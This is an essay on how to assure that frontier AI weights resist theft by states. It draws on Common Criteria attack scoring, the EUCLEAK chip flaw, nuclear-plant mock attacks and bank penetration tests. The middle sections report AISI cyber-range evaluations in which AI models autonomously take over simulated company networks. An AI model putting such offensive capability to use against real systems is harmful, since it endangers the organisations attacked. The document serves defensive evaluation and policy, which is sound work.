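The sponsor first provides a security target. This document describes the product, the threats it should resist, its security functions and the conditions in which customers will use it. The evaluators then follow the scheme's methodology, Common Criteria (2022). They look for known weaknesses in public sources, study the design for new ones, and consider five kinds of attack:

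- bypassing the security functions
- tampering with the product or its data
- direct attacks, such as guessing passwords
- monitoring, which includes reading secrets from a chip's physical emissions
- misuse, where poor instructions or confusing settings leave the product insecure

Vulnerability analysis has five levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the search is more thorough at higher levels. At the lowest two, evaluators need to know only what they could learn from security mailing lists and bulletins. From VAN.3 upward, they also read conference papers and university theses and examine at least part of the implementation, such as the source code. At VAN.4 and VAN.5, they plan the search in advance and cover all the design evidence.

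For each plausible weakness within the chosen level, the evaluators write a test that a colleague could repeat, then run it. They don't always have to finish the attack. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, for example, they can estimate how long an attacker would need to find the rest.

### The points table

The evaluators give each attack points for five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Points |
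|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layperson 0; proficient person 3; expert 6; experts in several different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted (shared under nondisclosure agreements) 3; sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
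| Access | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy (less than a day) 1; moderate (less than a month) 4; difficult (a month or more) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Access can also depend on how many samples of the product the attacker needs. The evaluators treat an attack as impossible if the attacker can't get enough access to finish it, such as when an attack on a key takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week.

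The total puts the attack in one of five bands.

| Total | Band | Levels for which this is the highest band to resist | Matching assurance packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3 | EAL4 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | VAN.4 | EAL5 |
| 20 to 24 | High | VAN.5 | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None | None |

A product must resist every attack in its own band and the lower ones. A product therefore fails at VAN.5 if a single attack that scores 21 succeeds, although it could still pass at VAN.4. Buyers usually see an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a package that also covers design documents, testing and delivery. The last column comes from CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), a list of corrections by the board that maintains the standard.

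The points come from the 2022 edition of the methodology. Laboratories still used that edition for certificates issued in 2026, according to *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish laboratory Combitech. ISO/IEC published a new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026.

According to the 2022 text, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Smartcards already have their own table. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, explains that the smartcard method scores finding a weakness separately from exploiting it. The smartcard bands are also higher, so a reader needs to know which table the evaluators used. A total of 24 is at the top of the High band in the general table but only Enhanced-Basic for a smartcard. The EU version, ENISA's *Application of Attack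 Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), adds a factor for attackers who need sample chips with known secrets.

Scoring the two stages separately makes sense for a bank that has issued a million cards, because criminals must repeat the exploitation stage for each card. A thief who wants one developer's weights needs to succeed only once, so the total effort matters more.

### A short attack and a long one

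The table below scores a few days' work by one proficient person and a long project by experts with inside knowledge of the design.

| Factor | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four days: 1 | Eight months: 19 |
| Expertise | One proficient person: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
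| Total | 5 (Basic) | 38 (Beyond High) |

A product fails at every level if the short attack succeeds against it, but it can still pass at every level if the long attack does, because the long attack's score of 38 is 13 points above the start of the Beyond High band. If the long attack also required difficult access and several kinds of bespoke equipment, it would score 57, the table's maximum.

A much less ambitious attack can also be Beyond High. One expert working for seven months with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access scores 19 + 6 = 25. A product can therefore be certified at the highest level even if a patient expert working alone could break it. By comparison, an operation rated OC4 on RAND's scale has 100 people and a year.

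The table also can't distinguish between state attackers. Seven months and five years both score 19 points, and three experts in different fields score the same 8 points as a thousand. An attack could score 57 points whether it was an ordinary state operation or a state's top priority.

Evaluators also don't look hard for attacks of this kind. FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains that evaluators don't have to test weaknesses beyond the level the sponsor has chosen and tend to disregard attacks two or more bands above it. It adds that they typically won't recognize weaknesses that only a very capable attacker could exploit. A VAN.5 certificate is thus good evidence that a product resists criminals who can spend a few months on an attack, but it isn't evidence for or against the product resisting a state. Some certified products may well be strong enough to do so, since an attack that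 scores 25 or more could be one that nobody can carry out.

A state may also have done some of the work before the attack begins. Suppose an attack takes one expert (6 points) a month (4), with specialized equipment (4), easy access (1), and design documents that only a few engineers have seen (11). The total is 26, so the product passes at VAN.5. If a spy at the manufacturer has already copied the documents, the 11 points for the difficulty of getting them no longer apply, and the remaining effort scores only 15, which is Moderate. The same documents would help the state attack every customer who bought the product.

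The points don't account for motivation. Common Criteria notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary skills and resources, but that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation. So the score measures how much effort an attack takes, and someone has to judge separately whether a state would make that effort to get the weights.

### What the sponsor decides

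The sponsor chooses the VAN level, which parts of the product to include, and what to assume about the customer's premises and staff. It bases the level on a risk assessment that the scheme does not cover. The sponsor therefore has much of the freedom that management has under SOC 2, but a VAN level means roughly the same thing for every product scored with the same table.

An example in the methodology shows how much the assumptions matter. Users type a code of at least four digits at a terminal. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects simple sequences such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes, or 5,026 without the 14 forbidden sequences. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average,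 the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. A layperson could do this within a week, and the attack scores 1 point.

The example assumes that nobody controls access to the terminals. If the sponsor had instead assumed that the terminals were in a guarded room, where a stranger could stay for only a few minutes, the evaluators could rule out the attack. The terminal might then pass with the same weak codes, but the customer would have to provide the guard.

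Another common assumption is that the people who run the product can be trusted. According to the CCMB document, "administrators are assumed to adhere at all times to the policies" in the security target, although some targets assume less trust. This is reasonable for a manufacturer, which can't control whom its customers hire. But a state could bribe an administrator, and an evaluation that made this assumption would not have considered that attack. The analysis also leaves out weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves, as opposed to mistakes in how the product uses them.

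The sponsor's choices can give the same product two different grades. Combitech lists two 2026 certificates for the same pair of Kyocera printers, one at EAL2 and the other at EAL1. Each certificate is based on a different published set of requirements.

### A certified device in an insecure company

Suppose a developer follows the SL5 draft, which requires certified encryption devices around weight enclaves, and uses these devices to connect two buildings. A foreign agency that intercepts the traffic can't read it. But the developer's staff could still use settings the evaluators didn't test, or run an unencrypted cable around the devices to fix an outage. The devices also wouldn't stop an engineer from copying the weights to a drive and taking it home. The certificate would still be correct in all these cases, because it covers only the devices, and the developer's staff are responsible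 for everything else.

Combining certified products creates problems too. Common Criteria warns that weaknesses that are hard to exploit individually may be easier to exploit together. It has a separate procedure for products made of certified parts. Evaluators check, for example, whether the combined product turns on a service they assumed was off when they evaluated one of the parts. Applying this procedure to a developer's whole network would be very difficult because the network has many parts and changes constantly.

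The scheme is better suited to small, single-purpose devices, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. A developer could require VAN.5 for that hardware and then pay the laboratory to keep looking for attacks above 25 points.

### EUCLEAK

Even for attacks within the top level, a certificate depends on evaluators finding the weakness. In 2024, the security research company NinjaLab described a flaw called EUCLEAK that evaluators had missed for years. It affected the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove who they are when they log in, which relies on an Infineon security chip to protect its secret key.

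NinjaLab first studied a similar Infineon chip in the Feitian A22, an open platform that made the chip easier to examine. The researchers worked out how Infineon's software produced digital signatures and found that the time taken by one step, a modular inversion, depended on secret values. They detected these timing differences in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover the secret key. They then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci. An attacker needed physical access to the device to extract its secret key, but could then use the key to clone the device. The flaw also affected newer Infineon chips.

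According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. In *EUCLEAK*, his slides on the research, Roche quotes marketing that describes the chip family as suitable for certification up to "EAL6+ (high)". Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack in late 2024 at someone's request. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's BSI also had the flaw and needed recertification because they met the criteria only with updated software. This suggests that BSI considered the attack easy enough to matter.

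If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.9 to the 80th power, or about 1 in 4,600. More likely, each had a much smaller chance, or the evaluators used similar methods and missed the flaw for the same reason. The number of evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

In 2021, NinjaLab published a similar attack on an NXP security chip in Google's Titan login key. Roche notes that the NXP chips were already old and had last been certified under Common Criteria in 2015. These two cases can't show what share of certified products has serious flaws, and EUCLEAK was no use to a criminal who could only attack over the internet. But a spy might be able to borrow an engineer's login key, clone it, and return it before she noticed. The clone could help the spy pose as her, although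 a system that also required a password would be harder to enter.

### Scores built on human time and skill

EUCLEAK also became easier to exploit once NinjaLab had published its method, and AI could make many attacks easier at once. In the earlier example, an expert needed seven months and the attack scored 25. If an AI model shortened the work to three weeks (4 points) and let a merely proficient person direct it (3 points), the attack would score 7. The unchanged product would then fail at the lowest level instead of passing at the highest.

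The total might fall less while few people had access to the model. The methodology treats equipment as bespoke if its distribution is restricted, so an unreleased AI model could add 7 points, for a total of 14. These points would disappear once a comparable model became public, but a state that had stolen the unreleased model's weights could use the model before then.

Models of this kind already exist. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. CERT-EU, which helps protect EU institutions from cyberattacks, has also built an AI system for penetration testing. Evaluators could use similar systems to find more weaknesses before a product goes on sale. They need this help with software.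 GlobalPlatform mentions that large amounts of complex code are difficult to analyze in a limited time.

The methodology partly allows for such changes. When evaluators assess a combination of certified products, they reconsider an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. But a product that nobody re-evaluates keeps a certificate based on the old scores. A committee revising the ISO version of the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), reports progress on a points table for image-recognition AI, but in that table the AI is the target of the attack.

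### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

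A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the newer Mythos Preview's improvement over the earlier version's 3 of 10 could be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

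Common Criteria scores products, not networks, but a rough comparison is still useful. Twenty hours of an expert's work would score about 1 point for time and 6 for expertise, assuming public knowledge, free access and standard equipment. If a layperson could get the same result from an AI model in a day, the score would fall from 7 to 0. Both scores are Basic, so a product open to this attack would fail at every level even without AI. Certificates at VAN.5 depend on much longer attacks than the ones in these ranges.

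AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on how long human experts need for them. In February, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The longest task in the test takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, about 83 times as long as the longest task. Going from 12 hours to 1,000 would take 6.4 doublings, or about 30 months at AISI's February estimate and 51 months at its earlier estimate of eight months per doubling. AISI cautions that its trend is not a prediction. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and a long attack may be difficult in ways that short tasks are not. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than the trend, so it may take less than 30 months.

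### What the ranges leave out

In both of AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to a small, vulnerable network. No defenders are looking for it, much of the usual security software is missing, and it is not penalized for setting off alerts. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

A state stealing weights would first have to get into the network and then work there unnoticed. "The Last Ones" ends once the model controls the network, but a weight thief would still have to get terabytes of data out. The ranges also can't test the offline parts of a state operation, such as getting a spy hired or tampering with a chip before delivery. These parts matter more against a developer that keeps its best model on an isolated network.

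*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more generally that capability tests identify harm a model could do, but risk also depends on how often attackers would use that capability and how much damage they would cause. Practical constraints may make an attack unattractive even if a model can carry it out. This is a good reason not to read 6 out of 10 as a 60 percent chance of a successful break-in. But these constraints offer a frontier developer limited reassurance, because a state that badly wants the weights will put up with a lot of inconvenience.

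The results could also understate what the models can do. AISI limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A state could use far more tokens. AISI is now developing ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

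## Nuclear plants and banks: a described attacker and live exercises

Common Criteria evaluators attack a product in a laboratory. US nuclear plants and many European banks go further by letting a mock attacker target the whole organization while its staff try to stop the attack. At nuclear plants, the government also decides what kind of attacker the guards must be able to defeat.

### The attacker in the regulations

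The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. The NRC says that since 1979 its regulations have included a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to stop. One version covers sabotage and applies to power plants. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also defend against a version that covers theft, because they handle material that could be used in nuclear weapons.

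The public text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who may arrive as one group or several, through one entrance or many, with:

- military skills, a willingness to kill or be killed, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment
- help from an insider, who may only supply information or may disable alarms and join the fighting
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents
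- land and water vehicles, including vehicle bombs

The plant must also be able to withstand an internal threat and "a cyber attack". The regulation doesn't describe the cyber attack any further, so the attacker could be an amateur or a thousand professionals.

The regulation doesn't give the number of armed attackers either, because the NRC keeps such details secret. In the 1990s, the NRC assumed three attackers and one insider who only passed on information, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC assumed a larger force after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in April 2003 it ordered existing plants to meet new requirements. NRC (2005) proposed making these requirements general rules. The updated rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

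Keeping part of the description secret makes sense, since attackers who knew the number could bring more people. But outsiders then can't judge whether the NRC has chosen a realistic number. Congress is better able to judge because it receives a classified report on the exercises as well as a public one.

### How a mock attack works

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to evaluate security at these sites at least once every three years, using mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

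The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency ran the exercises in 2025. Inspectors first walk around the site, learn where the guards will stand and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with technical support from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command.

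A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios on the real site. The plant fields a second team of guards for the exercise so that its normal guards can keep protecting the plant. Both sides use electronic equipment to simulate weapons and explosives. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a fuel factory, they may also try to steal nuclear material.

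The NRC sorted the results into four categories.

| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's approved strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy effectively | 2 |
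| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so the inspectors could not judge the result | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants. The NRC canceled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

About 6 percent of the exercises were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, and never more than two in a year. All eight led to Green findings, the lowest of four grades, which the NRC uses for problems of "very low" security significance. A plant with a Green finding must correct the problem but faces no further regulatory action.

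The results were much worse in the 1990s. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers despite strengthening their security before the tests, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, a longtime critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that performance has improved significantly since then but estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The improvement is more impressive if today's guards also face a larger force.

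The results are better evidence about the industry than about any one plant. A plant that wins two exercises could still lose up to 78 percent of similar attacks, at 95 percent confidence, by the formula used earlier for clean samples in SOC 2 audits. After a single exercise, if the plant wins it, the upper bound is 95 percent. Inspectors also have evidence from studying the plant's barriers, alarms and training.

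The exercises also mainly test guards. The NRC checks cybersecurity through separate inspections, which produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Almost all of the 61 findings were of very low significance, and the NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programs mature. But an AI developer worried about remote theft would need live tests of cybersecurity, the area where the nuclear regime relies most on ordinary inspections.

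### Handing the exercises to the plants

The NRC is now giving the plants more control over the exercises. In April 2026, the commissioners approved a plan for the agency to stop running the mock attacks after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 and instead observe a single exercise that the plant conducts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026).

This goes further than the NRC's staff had proposed. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, recommended two exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. King also wanted to let plants write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The commissioners approved a larger role for plants but kept the NRC to one exercise of its own per inspection until the changeover.

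The NRC will also stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that removing the labels would help both sides focus on learning instead of on who won. This is plausible, because King reports that the labels led to disputes over scenarios, and guards who fear a bad grade have a reason to prefer an easy exercise.

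But outsiders use the grades to see how many exercises plants lose. King says the NRC will have to change its annual report to Congress because it will no longer decide formal outcomes. The public may therefore no longer get that count. A regulator could keep both the training and the public count by grading some exercises and using others for training.

King also announced two changes to the attacks themselves. The NRC will limit how many of the design basis threat's attributes a scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. It will also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and assess them in other ways. King concedes that people may think the exercises no longer test the whole threat. That would be a reasonable view of any single exercise, but different exercises could test different parts.

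Groom argues that plant operators can make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own sites. A visiting team could miss a weakness that every guard knows about. But operators also have a reason to keep such weaknesses out of the scenario. Lyman recalls that in the 1990s the industry proposed running its own exercises, and that the NRC's lead tester called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

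For now, the NRC still reviews and approves the scenarios, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The arrangements after 2028 are less clear. Safford's memo refers to moving away from mock attackers and equipment provided by the NRC, and the staff have until June 2028 to present a plan. Lyman considers the change legally dubious. The law requires the NRC to "conduct" the evaluations, and it is at least debatable whether watching a plant's own exercise meets that requirement.

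### Fewer prescribed measures, the same attacker

In June 2026, the NRC proposed removing many detailed requirements while keeping the design basis threat (*Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). A plant would no longer need at least ten armed responders and would instead decide how many it needed to defeat the described attacker. The proposal would also remove the requirement for a fixed lighting level, because modern sensors can detect intruders in the dark. Plants could rely partly or wholly on the police or other outside armed responders, but relying on them wholly would require the commissioners' approval.

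Nuclear plants, like companies under SOC 2, can choose their methods, but they can't choose a weaker attacker. If one plant could defeat the described force with six guards and thick walls, and another needed fifteen guards, both could comply. This keeps the advantages of flexible criteria without letting a company save money by underestimating the threat.

Removing the ten-guard minimum would also make the tests more important, because an inspector can easily count ten guards but needs good evidence to decide whether six are enough. The NRC is planning to have the plants run the mock attacks themselves at the same time as it proposes to remove the minimum. The proposed rule would also require each guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year.

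NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in an agency statement that the proposal focuses on credible risks and removes unnecessary burdens. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to about $1 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the police an inadequate substitute for trained private guards but welcomes stronger protection for some fuels that terrorists might steal.

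The proposal would also change what counts as a successful attack. Plants now have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage of the spent fuel. The new goal would be to prevent a release of radioactive material that exceeds set doses. According to Lyman, a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island could then not count as sabotage. The NRC expects existing plants to meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. Still, a regulator can make a security requirement easier to meet by narrowing what counts as a successful attack, even if it doesn't change the description of the attacker.

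### Is "high assurance" more than reasonable assurance?

The NRC's security rules currently require "high assurance" that plants are protected, while its safety rules use "reasonable assurance". The difference might suggest that protection against deliberate attack requires a stronger standard than reasonable assurance.

The commissioners rejected this reading in October 2016. According to the June proposal, they decided that high assurance is "functionally equivalent" to reasonable assurance and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The proposal would replace "high" with "reasonable" in six places. The NRC extended the comment period in July and does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the older wording still stands. An NRC inspection manual already uses "reasonable assurance" for protection against the design basis threat.

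But the choice of word may have mattered in practice. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Persists with Higher than Necessary Hurdles*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors advanced reactors, complained of a "long-standing misapplication" of high assurance. It has also accused NRC staff of using the phrase to justify new demands on plants. If this is right, some staff treated "high" as a stricter standard despite the commissioners' decision.

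Accountants define reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. Under the NRC's version, a nuclear plant must be able to stop trained attackers with automatic weapons and inside help. This weakens the claim that reasonable assurance is what prevents a SOC 2 report from covering state attackers. The plant's task is demanding because the government has described a strong attacker and tests the guards against it. If a SOC 2 examination used a similar attacker description and similar tests, it could be far more informative about state attackers at the same level of assurance.

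However, the NRC and the accounting profession developed their standards separately, so their shared wording doesn't prove that both accept the same level of risk.

The risk also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose a defense stops 94 percent of serious attacks, about the share of NRC exercises in 2025 that were not rated ineffective. A plant that faced one such attack in 50 years would have a 6 percent chance of its defense failing. A developer that faced ten independent attempts would have a 46 percent chance of losing its weights at least once. Ten attempts on a leading developer over several years is not an extreme assumption, given how many operations RAND thinks the most capable states can mount. Assurance that is reasonable for reactors might therefore be too low for weights.

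### Enemies of the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), known as 10 CFR 50.13, limits what the NRC can require of plants. An applicant for a reactor license doesn't have to provide measures "for the specific purpose" of protection against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", or against the effects of weapons used in US defense activities.

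The 1967 wording covers applicants for licenses and amendments but doesn't mention companies that already hold a license. The newer rules for advanced reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*, extend the same relief to license holders too.

The 1967 rule and the design basis threat can be read together because the design basis threat describes what the attackers can do, not who sent them. A plant must have guards who can stop the described team, and those guards would presumably resist it even if a foreign government had sent it. But the plant doesn't have to install air defenses or prepare to fight an army, though the 1967 rule doesn't prevent a company from doing more than is required.

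There are good reasons to draw such a line. A private company can't deter a foreign government by threatening retaliation, and it couldn't legally own some defenses. National defense also benefits everyone, so it would be odd to make one electricity company pay for all of it. King similarly wants exercises to remain "reasonable for a private security force to defend against".

These reasons apply only partly to model weights. A foreign army attacking a reactor would be visible and the US armed forces would respond, but the government might not know that a foreign agency had copied weights, because the agency would try to avoid being noticed. It is also not obvious which countries count as enemies in peacetime, when states spy on their trading partners too.

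Copying the 1967 rule for AI would excuse developers from planning for the attackers most capable of stealing their weights. This would be defensible only if a public agency took over defending against those attackers. For example, the government could require developers to stop OC4 operations and share responsibility with them for stopping OC5 operations, by vetting staff, checking hardware and warning developers about specific plots. Dividing responsibility by the attacker's capability would also be easier than dividing it by nationality, since a developer can't tell who is behind most attacks while they are happening.

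### How banks test against real attackers

Banks face state hackers and criminals over the internet, so their tests are closer to what an AI developer would need. The Bank of England launched its testing program, CBEST, in 2014. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo similar tests, known as threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years.

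First, the bank and its regulator choose important services to test, such as payments. A small control group inside the bank organizes the test and keeps it secret from the rest of the staff, including the people who watch for intruders.

Specialists in threat intelligence then study which groups attack similar banks, how those groups work, and what an outsider could learn about this bank. The testers turn the findings into scenarios. A bank that processes international payments might face a scenario based on a state group that steals money, while a small insurer might face one based on criminals who demand ransoms.

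The testers carry out these scenarios on the live systems that customers use. DORA's technical rules call for at least 12 weeks of active testing. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them some access so that they can test the inner defenses too. The control group can stop the test if it threatens to disrupt the bank.

Afterward, the testers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors follow up. Under DORA, the authority also issues an attestation that the test met the requirements. A bank could receive this attestation even if its defenses failed badly during the test.

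The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of CBEST findings, which have mostly described familiar weaknesses: poor passwords and badly stored credentials, unpatched or misconfigured systems, staff who fall for deception, and monitoring that misses intruders. The summaries don't report what share of banks stopped the testers, so they can't be compared directly with the NRC's counts.

Testers who imitate a sophisticated group can thus often succeed with ordinary methods, so any company has reason to fix basic problems before buying exotic defenses. The tests may also reveal little about how a bank would do against the hardest attacks, because the testers didn't need to attempt them.

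The NRC describes the same attacker for every power plant and changes the description slowly, which makes results comparable. The attacker in a bank's exercise is based on recent intelligence about that bank, which is more realistic but makes it harder to compare banks.

### What testers can't imitate

Passing either kind of exercise shows that real people using real defenses coped with a particular attack, which a SOC 2 opinion does not show. But the exercises differ from state operations in several ways.

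| | Nuclear mock attack | Bank test | State theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few days on site | At least 12 weeks of active testing under DORA | About a year for OC4, several for OC5 |
| Warning | The plant knows about the exercise and fields an extra guard force | Only the control group knows | None |
| Insiders | The scenario can assume inside help | The control group can give testers an employee's access | A real employee may cooperate or be under pressure |
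| Suppliers | The public threat description doesn't mention tampering before delivery | Testers can include suppliers that agree to take part | The state may compromise a supplier secretly |
| Legal and safety limits | Both sides simulate weapons | Testers must obey the law and avoid serious disruption | Few limits |

Of these differences, advance warning may be the easiest to reduce. The plants that lost to mock attackers in the 1990s had time to prepare, so their everyday security was presumably worse than the results suggested. Banks test their defenders without telling them. A nuclear plant can't do this safely, because guards with loaded weapons might mistake the mock attackers for real ones. An unannounced test of an AI developer's network defenders wouldn't carry that risk, though a test of the guards at its buildings might.

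Testing for insiders is harder. An organizer can give testers an engineer's access to learn how far a dishonest engineer could get, but the exercise can't determine whether a real engineer would accept a bribe. The developer has to estimate separately how likely the state is to recruit someone.

The same applies to suppliers. Testers can assume that one network device is compromised and see whether the other defenses hold, but they can't show that none of the developer's devices is already compromised.

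The limits can also make defenders look worse than they are. King mentions that simulations and pauses can distort an exercise, which is one reason he no longer wants a loss to count automatically as a violation. But in a long secret test, a defender's loss is usually much better evidence than a win. A state with a year and a willingness to break the law could probably reach any target that law-abiding testers reached in 12 weeks, and it might still succeed where they failed.

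### Staging a theft at an AI developer

A test of weight theft could combine the fixed attacker description used for nuclear plants with the secrecy and current intelligence used in bank tests. A government would specify the grade of attacker, such as OC4, and publish the assumed staff, time and budget, but could keep sensitive details about real groups secret. An outside team, chosen with the government's approval, would then write scenarios specific to the developer.

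The testers should not take the real weights, because a state could then steal the testers' copy. The developer could instead create a file of random numbers and protect it exactly as it protects the model. Random numbers barely compress, so the file should be as large as the compressed version of the model, which is what a thief would want. Only a small control group would know that the file was a decoy, and that group would stop the test if it endangered the real weights or the service to customers.

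The testers would start once from outside the company and once with the access of an ordinary employee. For each attempt, the organizers would record how far the testers got, when the developer's staff noticed, and how much of the file the testers had copied out by then.

Suppose the outgoing data rate is 63 kB per second, as in the earlier examples for the SL5 draft, and the file is 0.5 TB. A full copy takes about 92 days. If staff notice and stop the transfer on day 9, about 10 percent of the file has left. If they don't notice until day 100, the attacker has the whole file. A simple count of wins and losses would not show when staff stopped the transfer. The organizers could run a shorter test transfer and still learn a lot, since most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone notices.

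The developer and the government would need to agree in advance on what counts as a loss. If only a complete copy counted, a developer whose staff noticed the copying when it was 95 percent complete would pass. But a developer whose last barriers worked perfectly would still fail if any access to the weight store counted. Reporting each stage separately would make it harder to hide a bad result by choosing a convenient definition.

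Twelve weeks of testing every three years covers only about 8 percent of the time, and the developer might change its network completely the month after the testers leave. More frequent small tests could cover such changes, with a large exercise every year or two. The developer could run the small tests itself, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the large exercise if an independent team ran it.

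The results would also be useful to spies. For this reason, the NRC publishes how many problems it found but withholds the details of serious security findings. A developer could do the same by publishing the grade of attacker, the length of the test, the testers' starting access and the broad outcome, while keeping the attack routes secret. Averages would be less informative than they are for nuclear plants, because there are so few frontier developers. If there were five, each tested every three years, the public would get fewer than two results a year, so each result would need enough published detail to show what kind of attack the developer had stopped.
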